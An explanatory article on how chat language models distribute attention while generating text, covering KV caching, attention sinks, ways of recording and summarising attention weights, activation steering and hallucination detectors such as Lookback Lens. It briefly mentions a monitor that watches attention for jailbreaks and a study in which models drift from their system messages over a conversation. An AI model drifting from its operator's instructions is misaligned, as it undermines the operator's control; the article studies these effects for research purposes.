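# Which tokens a language model attends to while generating text, and how interventions change this

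## How a chat model uses attention while it writes

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It works in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and produces them one at a time. Each new token is added to the text so far, and the model runs again to produce the next. Most chatbots use the transformer, a 2017 design in which a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token it processes, the model gives every token up to that point an attention weight between 0 and 1, and these weights add up to 1. Anyone with access to the model's internals can record the weights, which seem to show which tokens led the model to write its answer.

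Whether such explanations hold depends on the answers to three questions. As an answer grows, how does the model divide its attention among the operator's instructions, the user's question, and the words it has just written? How do attention and the answer change when researchers edit the weights or add vectors to the model's internal state? And how far does a finding extend beyond the prompt that produced it? All three questions require some background on how attention works, which one short exchange can illustrate.

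### From messages to a token sequence

Chat software displays a conversation as separate messages, but the model receives a single sequence of tokens. Each chat model comes with a chat template, a set of formatting rules that converts the messages into this sequence. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* gives an example for the chat model Zephyr-7B. The system message, where an operator puts standing instructions, asks for a friendly chatbot that talks like a pirate. The user message asks, "How many helicopters can a human eat in one sitting?" Zephyr's template puts a marker for the role, system or user, before each message and an end token after it. It then adds a marker for the assistant role, with nothing after it.

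That last marker, the generation prompt, is the only part of the sequence that shows whose turn it is. Without it, the model may extend the user's question instead of answering it. Zephyr, given the marker, replied, "Matey, I'm afraid I must inform ye that humans cannot eat helicopters", and kept up the pirate talk for several more sentences. Everything up to and including the assistant marker is prompt tokens, and everything from "Matey" on is generated tokens.

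Markers occupy positions in the sequence just as words do, so the model can attend to them too. Models can use different markers even when they share a base model, as Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr do. The gpt-oss models, which reason in writing before they answer, have a more elaborate format. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it adds roles for developers and tools, and it separates the model's output into channels for reasoning, tool calls and the answer that users see. On competition mathematics problems, the smaller of the two models writes more than 20,000 reasoning tokens on average, so the question can be that far back by the time the visible answer begins.

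### One pass over the prompt, then one token at a time

Hugging Face's *Deep dive into Text Generation Inference with LLMs* divides generation into two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, the model processes all the prompt tokens in a single pass. The model is a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads, small units that work in parallel. For every token, a head uses three vectors, each produced by multiplying the token's current internal state by a matrix of numbers learned in training. Roughly, the query represents the information to look for in the context, the key is what queries are matched against, and the value is the content a token contributes when a query matches its key.

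The causal mask restricts each query to matching the keys at its own position and earlier ones. Later tokens therefore cannot change an earlier token's keys and values, so the software stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them. Hugging Face's *Caching* explains that each layer has its own cache.

At the last prompt position, the model turns its final internal state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling rule picks one. Suppose it picks "Matey", and that "Matey" is a single token. A decoding step is one forward pass that produces one new token, so the pass over the prompt is the first step. In the second step, the model takes in only "Matey". Every head computes a query for it and compares this query with the cached keys and the new token's own key, and each layer adds the new key and value to its cache. The model then produces the next token, and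 the cycle repeats until the model produces an end token or reaches a length limit.

The cache leaves out old queries because, as Raschka explains in *kv cache*, computing later tokens requires only the earlier keys and values. Caching saves computation, but the model must still compare each new query with every key in the cache. With a 50-token prompt, that means 51 keys at the second decoding step and 149 at the hundredth, 99 of them from the answer itself. The prompt's share of the keys therefore shrinks at every step, regardless of how much attention the prompt receives.

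### From query and key to attention weight

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and with it the formula that most attention layers still use. For a token with query $q$, and for the keys $k_1, \dots, k_t$ and values $v_1, \dots, v_t$ that it can reach, one head computes

$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_t}}, \qquad o = \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_t v_t .$$

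The score $s_j$, called the attention logit of token $j$, is the dot product of the query and the token's key, divided by the square root of their length $d$. The middle expression, the softmax, turns logits into attention weights $\alpha_j$. The head's output $o$ is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ helps training because long vectors tend to have large dot products, and large logits can leave the softmax with very small gradients.

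Attention can be calculated by hand for the three-token context "humans cannot eat". In this example, the model is processing "eat", and the query is (2, 2, 0, 0). The vectors have four entries, so the divisor is 2.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Logit | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| humans | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | (10, 0) |
| cannot | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | (0, 10) |
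| eat | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | (10, 10) |

The exponentials sum to 11.107, and dividing each by that sum gives the weights. The output is 0.665 × (10, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 10) + 0.090 × (10, 10), or about (7.55, 3.35). A real head does the same with vectors that typically have 64 or 128 entries.

The weights depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 5, 4 and 3 would give the same three weights, because the common factor cancels out of the fraction. This also means that a token can lose attention even if its own logit stays the same. If the logit of "eat" rose from 0 to 2, the weight of "humans" would fall from 0.665 to 0.422. A drop in attention to the system message can therefore mean that the message matches the query less well, or only that something else matches it better.

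### Heads and layers

A model performs this calculation many times at every step, once for each head in each layer. The original transformer had eight heads in each attention layer. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 28 layers of 16 heads for the smallest model in the Qwen3 family, 36 layers of 32 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 64 layers of 64 for the largest model without specialised sub-networks. One decoding step in these models yields 448, 1,152 or 4,096 separate attention distributions, and a 500-token answer from the 8-billion-parameter model yields 576,000. Several heads in these models share one set of keys and values to save memory, but each has its own queries and so its own weights. A statement such as "the model attends to the question" is always a summary of some selection of these distributions.

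In gpt-oss-120b, which has 36 layers of 64 heads, every other layer restricts attention to a window of the last 128 tokens. Once the answer is longer than that window, heads in these layers cannot attend to the system message and can use its content only indirectly. OpenAI also gave each head a learned extra term in the denominator of the softmax, which lets the head attend to nothing. If that term were 1 in the example above, the weights would be 0.610, 0.225 and 0.083, and 8 per cent of the attention would go to no token. Heads without this option often put their surplus on an attention sink, a token, usually the first, that receives much attention although it carries little meaning.

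Some recent models have layers with no attention weights to record. The model described in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) uses softmax attention in 12 of its 48 layers. The other 36 compress the context into a fixed-size summary that does not show each token's share. In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that 9 of 25 published models from 2024 and 2025, and 17 of 27 from 2026, mix these two kinds of layer or mix short-range and long-range attention. All eleven leading open-weight models they compared kept some form of direct access to individual tokens. Attention can therefore still be recorded in these models, but the records may cover only a fraction of the layers.

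### Where a head reads and what it copies

Each token position has a vector, called the residual stream, that is passed from layer to layer. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector that represents the token itself, and every layer adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a channel that all the layers communicate through and that does no processing of its own. Attention heads take their input from the stream and add their output back to it. So do the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the other main component of a layer, but they work on each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions.

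A head's queries and keys determine its weights, and therefore which tokens it reads from. Its values determine what it copies, together with the output matrix, which translates the head's output before it enters the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues showed that these two functions separate completely in the algebra of a single head. For example, changing the value of "humans" in the table to (0, 0) leaves its weight at 0.665, still by far the largest, but the token then contributes nothing and the output becomes (0.90, 3.35).

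The separation between where a head attends and what it copies does not hold across layers. What an early head copies changes the residual stream, and later heads compute their queries and keys from that changed stream. A change in what an early head copies can therefore change where later heads attend. Elhage and colleagues worked this out on toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs. The same thing can happen in a chat model, through its dozens of layers and the MLPs between them.

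### Activation steering

Researchers can make such changes deliberately. Activation steering alters a model's behaviour at run time by changing its activations, the vectors it computes internally, without changing its parameters. Researchers usually do this by adding a steering vector, which *LocUS* (2026) describes as a natural operation because the residual stream is additive. They commonly construct the vector by running the model on texts that display some behaviour and on texts that do not, averaging the activations for each set, and subtracting one average from the other. A multiplier sets the strength. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) computed vectors this way for behaviours such as making up facts, and shifted Llama 2 Chat's answers in either direction by adding or subtracting them. An inherent weakness of the method,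 which *LocUS* also notes, is that the vector picks up every difference between the two sets. For example, if the pirate texts in a collection were also the shorter ones, a pirate vector would also partly represent brevity.

The vector can be added at several places, and its effect depends largely on whether it changes where a head reads or what the head passes on. Rimsky and colleagues added theirs to the residual stream, which alters queries, keys, values and MLP outputs together, as Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik point out in *Don't Lose Focus* (2026). In *DISCO* (2025), Torop, Masoomi and colleagues added vectors inside the heads instead. Adding a vector to the queries changes where a head reads. Adding the same vector to all the values leaves the attention weights unchanged and adds that vector to the head's output, because the weights sum to 1; earlier work had added vectors to the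 head output directly. Adding the same vector to every key has no effect, because it shifts all of a query's logits by the same amount, for example from 2, 1, 0 to 5, 4, 3, which leaves the weights unchanged. In Torop and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, steering queries, values or both gave the best results in 13 of 16 experiments.

Because of the KV cache, the effect of a steering vector depends on when it is added as well as where. Rimsky and colleagues added their vectors only at positions after the user's prompt, so the keys and values of the system message and the question were the same as in the unsteered model. Torop and colleagues steered every position, so a vector added to the values was already in the cache when the model generated the first word of its answer.

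## Recording attention at each decoding step

Software that runs a chat model doesn't need a layer's attention weights after computing that layer's output, and fast software never holds them all in memory. To see where a model attended, researchers have to set up recording before generation or run the model over the finished text again. The recording contains thousands of numbers for every generated token. Reducing them to one figure requires several choices, and depending on those choices, the figure for attention to the prompt at a single decoding step can be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.85.

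### Getting the weights out of the model

Hugging Face's *Attention backends* describes the programs, called backends, that can calculate attention in Transformers, an open-source library for running language models. The basic backend, called eager, writes the full matrix of attention weights to memory, with one row for each query and one column for each key. FlashAttention and similar programs, known as kernels, process the keys and values in small blocks and keep only running totals. They produce the same head outputs faster, but they can't return the full matrix because they never store it.

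The simplest remedy is to load the model with the eager backend and set it to return attention weights during generation. According to Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*, the result has one element per generated token, each containing one array per layer, arranged by head, query and key. The forum thread *Understanding attention output from generate method in GPT model* gives an example from GPT-2, in which the prompt "The dog is running" has four tokens and the model adds two. The first element holds a 4 × 4 matrix for every head, because the first decoding step processes the whole prompt. Only the last row corresponds to the first generated token. At the second step, the cache supplies the earlier keys, so each head adds a single row of five weights.

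Beam search develops several candidate answers at once and keeps the best one. According to a reply in the forum thread *T5*, the returned data can be longer than the chosen answer because the discarded candidates can be longer. Producing one answer at a time avoids this mismatch.

The alternative to eager mode is to keep the fast kernel and recompute only the weights of interest. At a decoding step, each head has one new query and the earlier keys are already in the cache, so recomputing the weights takes only the dot products and the softmax. Hugging Face's library accepts a custom attention function that receives the queries, keys and values and can return weights along with the head outputs. This function can use the fast kernel for the outputs and compute one row of weights separately.

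The recomputation has to use the query and key vectors exactly as the model uses them. Most current models rotate these vectors to encode each token's position, and unrotated vectors give different weights. The recomputation also has to apply the model's mask. Hugging Face warns that a custom function receives no mask unless the user registers one for it, and without a mask, prompt tokens can attend to tokens that come after them. The weights still sum to 1 without the mask, so checking their sum doesn't detect the error. A better check is to multiply the recorded weights by the values and compare the result with the head's output in the unmodified model.

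### What the recording costs

The memory needed depends mostly on whether the software records whole matrices or single rows. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads and a context of 4,096 tokens, the full matrices contain 32 × 32 × 4,096 × 4,096 attention weights. At 2 bytes per weight, they take about 34 GB, roughly twice the size of an 8-billion-parameter model at the same precision. One new row per head contains 32 × 32 × 4,096 weights and takes about 8 MB, so a 500-token answer to a prompt of that length produces about 4.5 GB of rows. If the software sums the weights over four groups of tokens at each step and discards the rest, the record for the same answer takes about 4 MB.

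Nearly all of the 34 GB records attention within the prompt, which a study of the answer does not need. Because the library can switch backends without reloading the model, a researcher can process all but the last prompt token with a fast kernel, then switch to eager attention for that token and the answer. Each recorded step then yields only one row of attention weights per head in each layer.

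*LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors attention during generation for signs of hallucination (invented content) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to produce forbidden content). It needs the eager backend at every step. On Llama 2 13B, a decoding step took 6 or 8 per cent longer with the extraction, bookkeeping and monitor, depending on the version. *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time* (Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi, 2026) describes eager mode as significantly slower than optimised kernels. The two accounts probably differ because eager mode computes only one row of attention per decoding step, but every row of the prompt during prefill. *LEMON* also timed only one example, and a longer context would take more time.

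Closed models, which users can reach only through a provider's service, do not expose attention weights, so methods that depend on these weights work only on models with public parameters. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) acknowledge this limitation of their own detector in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*.

### Layers that restrict or replace attention

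In some models, several query heads share the same keys and values. A layer with 32 query heads and 8 sets of keys still produces 32 rows of attention weights, so recomputing them means comparing each cached key with four queries.

A sliding-window layer also yields a row, but tokens outside the window have a weight of exactly zero, and the software may have deleted their keys. The row can then be shorter than the context, and its first entry might belong to token 900 instead of token 1. The zeros also affect averages across layers. In gpt-oss-120b, half the layers attend only to the last 128 tokens, so once the answer is longer than that, the prompt's attention mass averaged over all layers cannot exceed 0.5. Reporting the two kinds of layer separately avoids this artefact.

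In sparse attention, a selection step picks a limited set of earlier tokens for each query, and the softmax runs over only that set. A zero weight in such a layer means that the selection step left the token out, so the record should include the selected positions as well as the weights.

Layers that compress the context into a fixed-size summary are often called linear attention. For some of these layers, a researcher can recover a coefficient for each earlier token. These coefficients can be negative and need not sum to 1, so averaging them with attention weights is not meaningful.

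### Matching a row of weights to an output token

At each decoding step after the first, the query comes from the token the model has just generated, and the output is the next token. In the pirate example, the model produces "Matey" using the row of attention weights whose query is at the end of the assistant marker, and it produces the comma that follows using the row whose query is at "Matey". If a plot labels each row with its input token, the weights used to produce a token therefore appear one row before the row labeled with that token.

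Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) state in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* that, with a prompt of $N$ tokens, the attention behind the $k$-th generated token comes from the query at position $N + k - 1$. For the first generated token, this is the position of the last prompt token. The same rule holds under teacher forcing, when a researcher feeds a finished answer through the model in one pass. Apart from rounding, that pass reproduces the attention weights from generation.

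The input token influences attention even when the labels are correct. Gupta and colleagues gave vision-language models, which take images as well as text, a photograph of a fruit and an unrelated arithmetic puzzle, and asked them to name the fruit and then solve the puzzle. In one answer by LLaVA-OneVision-7B, attention to the image was high at the step that produced "strawberry" and stayed high at the next step, when "strawberry" was the input and the output was only a full stop. The researchers attribute this to the relation between the word and the picture, and conclude that both the input and the output token influence the attention weights. A peak in attention can therefore reflect the word just written as well as the word about to be generated.

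The row is also complete before the software picks a token. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lookback Lens* that every candidate for the next token shares the same attention pattern. If the sampling rule had picked "Ahoy" instead of "Matey", the recorded weights for that step would have been the same.

### The attention sink

The largest weight in a row often goes to an attention sink. In Gupta and colleagues' example, the marker at the start of the sequence received about 30% of the attention, averaged over all layers and heads of LLaVA-OneVision-7B.

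Binkowski and colleagues trace the discovery of such sinks to 2024 work by Xiao and colleagues on streaming, where a model processes text of unlimited length. To limit memory use, streaming software cached only the most recent keys and values. The model's output broke down as soon as the first few tokens left the cache, and recovered when the software kept those tokens permanently. Replacing them with line breaks worked almost as well, so their content could not explain the recovery.

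The softmax partly explains this attention to the first token. A head's weights must sum to 1 even when nothing in the context matches its query, and the first token is the only one that every position can attend to. Sinks such as the start-of-sequence token also tend to have small value vectors, so a head can place half its attention there and copy very little. Researchers cited by Binkowski and colleagues argue that this is useful because it keeps the vectors of different tokens from blending together.

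Tokens other than the first can also be sinks. A common measure, the sink score, is the total attention a token receives divided by the number of tokens after it. When Binkowski and colleagues ranked tokens by this score in Llama 3.2 3B, the top token was almost always in the prompt, and the second usually was. Lower-ranked tokens were increasingly likely to be in the generated answer, especially for mathematics problems. Leaving out the first token therefore removes the largest sink but not the others. Leaving out every token with a high score removes too much, because some sinks have large value vectors and affect the head's output. Binkowski and colleagues found signs that their hallucination detector relied on sinks of this kind, although the pattern did not hold in every layer.

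The most direct correction is to exclude the sink and divide the remaining weights by their sum. The same division works for gpt-oss, where the surplus goes to a learned term instead of a token and the recorded weights sum to less than 1. Gupta and colleagues instead subtracted each group's mean attention over all decoding steps and examples from its attention at each step, which brought the opening marker close to zero. The result shows when a group receives more attention than usual, but not the absolute amount.

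Subtracting the mean can also mislead when the sink's weight varies. Suppose it falls from 0.50 to 0.40 between two steps while all other tokens keep their relative proportions. The prompt's mass rises from 0.35 to 0.42 and the answer's from 0.15 to 0.18, so both seem to gain attention, although their shares of the non-sink attention remain 70 and 30 per cent.

### From thousands of weights to one figure

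Any summary of attention starts with grouping the tokens. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026), for instance, divides the context into the system prompt, the question, the trigger for the response, and the answer so far. The new token's attention to itself also needs a group, and Gupta and colleagues count it separately from attention to earlier parts of the answer.

The next choice is whether to sum or average attention within each group. A sum gives the total attention to the group, and an average gives the attention to a typical token in it. Suppose a head gives a total of 0.35 to 100 prompt tokens, 0.15 to 5 generated tokens, and 0.50 to a sink at the start of the sequence.

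| Summary of this one row | Figure for the prompt |
|---|---|
| Attention mass, with the sink counted separately | 0.35 |
| Attention mass, with the sink counted as prompt | 0.85 |
| Share of the non-sink mass | 0.70 |
| Prompt average ÷ (prompt average + answer average), without the sink | 0.10 |
| The same ratio, with the sink counted as prompt | 0.22 |

The prompt holds 70 per cent of the non-sink mass, but the average prompt token receives 0.0035 and the average generated token 0.03, more than eight times as much. The prompt's share of the mass supports the claim that the model attends mostly to the prompt, but the averages do not. The prompt average also depends on tokens that receive no attention. If the user added another 100 tokens to the prompt and the head gave them no weight, the prompt's mass would stay at 0.35, but the prompt average divided by the sum of the two averages would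 fall from 0.10 to 0.06.

Averaging over heads or layers can also hide changes. If one head's attention to the prompt falls from 0.9 to 0.1 while another's rises from 0.1 to 0.9, their mean stays at 0.5. Gupta and colleagues, who average over all heads and layers, checked whether layers change together by splitting those of two models into early, middle and late groups. Late layers had the sharpest peaks and early layers were much flatter, but all three groups generally moved in the same direction. However, the test did not separate the heads within a layer. Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *G-IdiomAlign*, had Qwen3-8B find equivalents for idioms in other languages, with and without a definition in the prompt. Attention differed between the two conditions more in particular heads than across whole layers, so averaging over heads would obscure the differences.

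Work on vision-language models also supports selecting layers. The method for reducing hallucination in *When Looking Is Not Enough* (2026) performed better with layers chosen for the purpose than with one fixed layer or all layers. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) criticises an earlier detector for summing attention to the image over layers 5 to 18, arguing that some of these layers add noise and do not attend mainly to the image.

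A selection of heads made on one model does not carry over to the heads with the same numbers in another. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B both have 32 layers of 32 heads. Bar-Shalom and colleagues compared how each head divided its attention between the context and the answer at the same hallucinated token. Across the 1,024 pairs of heads with matching numbers, the correlation was 0.04. Even within one model, a researcher should select heads on one set of examples and measure the effect on another, because when heads are chosen for showing a large difference, part of that difference is due to chance.

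Instead of averaging over heads, Lan and colleagues take the highest weight that any head in a layer gives to a prompt token, then multiply these maxima across layers. A token therefore scores high only if some head attends to it strongly in nearly every layer. On 350 questions about short passages, using Llama 3.1 8B, the score reached 0.60 for ranking the tokens of the correct answer within the prompt, where 1 is perfect. Attention rollout, an older method that multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers, reached 0.15. Each result comes from the best decoding step of an answer, which makes every method look better. The score is also unsuitable for measuring attention mass, because it first spreads the attention to generated tokens evenly over the prompt.

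Tokens at the same position in different answers rarely have the same role. To compare many answers, Gupta and colleagues therefore had a language model label each generated token by its role, such as the name of the fruit or the transition to the puzzle, and averaged the attention within each role.

### The lookback ratio

The ratio of averages in the table has a name and a history. Chuang and colleagues introduced it as the lookback ratio, to detect contextual hallucinations, in which the prompt contains the correct facts but the answer departs from them. They hypothesised that such errors are related to how much a model attends to the context and how much to its own words. For a head with weights $\alpha_i$, a context of $N$ tokens and $t-1$ tokens generated so far, they compute

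$$A_{\text{context}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i, \qquad A_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{j=N+1}^{N+t-1}\alpha_j, \qquad LR_t = \frac{A_{\text{context}}}{A_{\text{context}} + A_{\text{new}}} .$$

The first generated token has no lookback ratio because there are no earlier generated tokens to average over. Some later work, such as that of Binkowski and colleagues, instead puts the average attention to the answer in the numerator, so a high value means less attention to the prompt.

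Chuang and colleagues had Llama 2 7B Chat write 1,000 news summaries and answer 2,655 questions from supplied documents, and GPT-4o marked the passages that the source text did not support. For each passage, they averaged each of the 1,024 heads' ratios over the passage's tokens and trained a linear classifier on these averages. They called this detector Lookback Lens and compared it with classifiers trained on hidden states, the vectors in the residual stream. The scores below are the probability, in per cent, that a detector ranks a random supported passage above a random hallucinated one, so 50 is chance.

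| Test | Lookback Lens | Hidden states, layer 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Marked passages, trained on questions, tested on summaries | 85.3 | 83.6 |
| Marked passages, trained on summaries, tested on questions | 82.0 | 84.7 |
| Eight-token windows, trained on questions, tested on summaries | 66.1 | 57.7 |
| Eight-token windows, trained on summaries, tested on questions | 66.0 | 58.8 |

Neither Lookback Lens nor the hidden-state classifiers were clearly better at judging marked passages. On eight-token windows, which are closer to real use because nobody has marked the errors in advance, Lookback Lens did better only when the detectors were tested on a different task from the one they were trained on. On the training task, the hidden-state classifiers scored above 94 and Lookback Lens about 86.

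Chuang and colleagues also used the detector to guide generation. They sampled eight possible continuations of eight tokens each, kept the one with the best score, and repeated this until the answer was complete. On another set of 1,000 news summaries, the proportion free of hallucination rose from 49.0 to 58.6 per cent. The method chooses among texts the model has already produced and does not alter its attention, so the result shows that the ratio predicts errors, but not that low attention to the context causes them.

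Later papers have kept the idea of Lookback Lens but criticised its details. *AggTruth* (2025) objects that the ratio counts the whole prompt as context, including the system prompt and the question, which may make it sensitive to changes in wording. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) notes that the detector works best when it uses every head in every layer. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* addresses both points by calculating a share for each of its four groups and keeping only the heads that best separate true from false answers, without losing accuracy. Binkowski and colleagues compared detectors on 28 combinations of model and dataset. Their own, which uses the highest sink scores of each head, came first in 23, but Lookback Lens was often only about 0.01 behind on a scale from 0.5 to 1.

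The lookback ratio may transfer between models less well than the first results suggested. Chuang and colleagues fitted a mapping between the heads of Llama 2 7B and those of the 13B version, then applied a detector trained on the smaller model to the larger one. It scored 73.5 and 78.2 on marked passages, compared with about 84 for a detector trained on the larger model. Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested lookback ratios on models from three families that the detector had not seen in training. The average score was 51.5, close to chance, and aligning the heads first raised it to 57.1. What a detector learns about particular heads seems to help little on an unrelated model.

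### A baseline for a growing answer

Attention to generated tokens can rise simply because there are more of them. Suppose a head gives the same weight to every token it can reach. With 100 prompt tokens, the generated tokens receive 20 per cent of the attention when there are 25 of them, 50 per cent when there are 100, and 80 per cent when there are 400. On a plot, this looks like a steady shift from the prompt to the generated text, although the head does not distinguish between them.

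Dividing the observed share by the uniform share corrects for this. If the generated tokens hold 30 per cent of the mass when there are 25 of them and 55 per cent when there are 100, their share nearly doubles, but it falls from 1.5 to 1.1 times the uniform share. In the example with the sink, the 100 prompt tokens make up 95 per cent of the non-sink tokens, so their 70 per cent of the mass is less than uniform attention would give them. The lookback ratio already includes a similar correction, because its two averages are equal under uniform attention, which gives a ratio of 0.5 however long the answer is.

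Real heads are far from uniform. Some attend almost entirely to the token before the current one, so from the third decoding step on, nearly all their attention goes to the generated answer, whatever the prompt contains. Compared with a uniform baseline, this would look like a strong preference for generated text. A researcher can test whether a particular prompt has an unusual effect by comparing the same head at the same decoding step across other prompts of similar length.

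## Where attention goes in models left unmodified

As the answer grows, attention returns to particular parts of the prompt when the next words depend on them, rather than simply drifting from the prompt to the answer. In models that reason at length, it also returns to particular sentences of the reasoning. Several studies have measured these shifts in unmodified models, although most only partly correct for the growing length of the text.

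### Answers that draw on two sources

Gupta and colleagues designed their fruit task, Fruit-Math, so that each answer needs two unrelated sources. It pairs 938 photographs of fruit, in 11 categories, with randomly chosen school arithmetic puzzles, and the model must answer with one sentence for the fruit and one for the number. They tested four open models on it, LLaVA-OneVision with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen2.5-VL with 3 and 7 billion.

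They divided the context into chunks, such as the image, the puzzle, the instruction, each template marker and the answer so far. A chunk can be a single token or, for an image, several thousand. For each chunk, they measured how far its attention mass was above or below its overall mean, then averaged these differences over answer tokens with the same role. Gemini, a Google model, assigned the seven roles.

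The table gives the difference in mean attention between two roles, on a scale where all attention sums to 1. A dash means no figure was reported.

| Attention to | Roles compared | LLaVA 0.5B | LLaVA 7B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Fruit's name, against the words before it | +0.063 | +0.061 | +0.048 | +0.030 |
| Puzzle | Number, against the words before it | +0.009 | +0.130 | +0.095 | +0.075 |
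| Instruction | Change of task, against the fruit's name | – | +0.044 | – | +0.012 |

Attention to the image peaked at the fruit's name, and attention to the puzzle peaked at the number. Attention to the instruction rose twice, once at the start of the answer and again around the change of task. When the researchers asked for the number first and the fruit second, the peaks swapped order. This control matters because attention weights sum to 1. Early in an answer, there is little generated text to take a share of the weight, so a source that the model always uses first could receive high attention for that reason alone.

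Models sometimes attended to the right source and still gave the wrong answer. LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B attended strongly to the puzzle while writing the number, yet fewer than 4 per cent of their numbers were correct. Gupta and colleagues suggest the smallest model's weak peak may reflect its trouble with arithmetic, but these two larger models had peaks ten times as high and were no more accurate.

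Two further tasks gave similar results. In the first, which asked two questions about one chart, attention to the image peaked once for each answer, whereas earlier work on vision-language models had described a steady decline. The second paired a photograph with a caption that contradicted it about where an object was, and asked for the location according to each. Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended to the image when describing the image and to the caption when describing the caption, and got both right in 50.7 per cent of cases. LLaVA-OneVision-7B attended mainly to the caption both times and got both right in 21.3 per cent. The difference in accuracy is consistent with the difference in attention, but the models also differ in training data, base model and the order in which they receive the image and the text.

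Attention to the answer so far rose throughout, which Gupta and colleagues take as evidence that models use their own output to stay fluent. The measurement doesn't establish this, because it subtracts the mean, and subtracting a constant cannot remove a trend. Suppose the answer so far receives 0.02, 0.06 and 0.10 of the attention at three successive points only because it is longer each time. The mean is 0.06, and the corrected values of −0.04, 0 and 0.04 rise just as steeply. Reversing the order of the tasks doesn't help, since the answer grows in either order.

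Comparing the measured attention with attention spread evenly over all tokens would remove part of the problem. With an even spread, 20 generated tokens would receive less than 1 per cent of the attention alongside an image of several thousand tokens, so their number alone could explain only a small rise. The rise may instead come from heads that favour recent tokens regardless of their content.

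The appendix reports one test on a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, which is the language model on which LLaVA-OneVision-7B builds. The model received an arithmetic puzzle and a short news item about an unnamed sport, and had to solve the puzzle and identify the sport. Attention peaked at the puzzle when the model wrote the number and at the news item when it named the sport. Attention to the instruction rose around the switch between tasks, and attention to generated text again increased. Gupta and colleagues say only that this hints at a wider pattern. The test covered one model on one task with a prescribed answer format, and ordinary chat answers rarely split so clearly into separate parts.

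### Instructions over a conversation

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, tested whether a model keeps following its system message throughout a conversation. They had two copies of Llama 2 Chat 70B talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system message, such as "Always reply in French." At every round they put a test question to one copy, and a short program scored whether the reply obeyed that copy's system message. Over 200 conversations, the average score fell as the rounds went on, and the model also began to adopt the other copy's instructions.

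To look for a cause, they tracked the attention mass on the system message during 12 conversations. In the attention head they show, the mass stayed almost constant within each reply and dropped sharply between replies.

If the system message's share of attention fell only because the conversation grew longer, most of the decline would occur within replies, where Li and colleagues found almost none. For example, if the system message and user message were 100 tokens each and the reply were 200, the system message's share under uniform attention would fall from 50 to 25 per cent during the reply, and then only to 20 per cent after another 100-token user message.

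Their explanation is based on a simplified transformer without MLPs. If the vectors of the system message lie in a narrow cone, and every head maps vectors in that cone to other vectors in it, then the text that the model generates also stays approximately inside the cone. A user's words can fall outside the cone and widen it, so that the system message occupies a smaller part of it. This would account for both the plateaus and the drops, but the size of a cone is only an analogy for attention mass. One of the proofs also assumes that the user's tokens are random, which real messages are not. It shows that such tokens widen the cone to the whole space once there are more than four times as many of them as the vectors have dimensions. For Llama 2 70B that is over 32,000 tokens, which is eight times the model's context window and far more text than the experiment had.

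The measurements are also limited. Li and colleagues measured the drift in behaviour in the 70-billion-parameter model but attention in the 7-billion one, and their published plot covers only one of the smaller model's 1,024 heads. Their formula for attention mass includes the first token of the sequence, which is usually the attention sink, so part of the plateau may come from attention to the sink rather than to the instructions. They describe the result as co-occurrence, with attention to the system message and obedience to it both declining over a conversation.

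Attention to instructions can also change within a reply. In Fruit-Math, it rose again in the middle of the answer, when the model had finished one task and had to identify the next. This does not contradict the earlier finding, because the Fruit-Math instructions were in a user message and the conversation had a single turn. Together, the two findings suggest that an average over a whole reply can hide the steps at which attention to instructions rises.

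### From reasoning to the final answer

Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer, so the answer can attend to that reasoning as well as to the prompt and its own earlier tokens. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) recorded how the final answer attends to the reasoning in three small models distilled from DeepSeek R1, which means they were trained on that larger model's output. For each model, they used 100 responses to competition mathematics problems and 100 to real user requests.

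Averaged over all heads and layers, answer tokens attended most to other parts of the answer, then to the reasoning. The question and its instructions received much less attention, and the markers around the reasoning received almost none. These figures are the total attention each segment received, so longer segments tend to score higher. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the questions may have received little attention because they were short and far from the answer.

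Length also distorted the search for heads that specialise in the reasoning. In the distilled Llama model, one head in the first layer gave the reasoning a large share of its attention, but this was because it spread its attention almost evenly over punctuation and prepositions, most of which were in the reasoning. Most of the ten heads with the largest shares were in the middle layers, for example layers 8 to 16 of the Llama model, where length had less effect. Few of these heads were induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, or retrieval heads, which copy facts out of long contexts.

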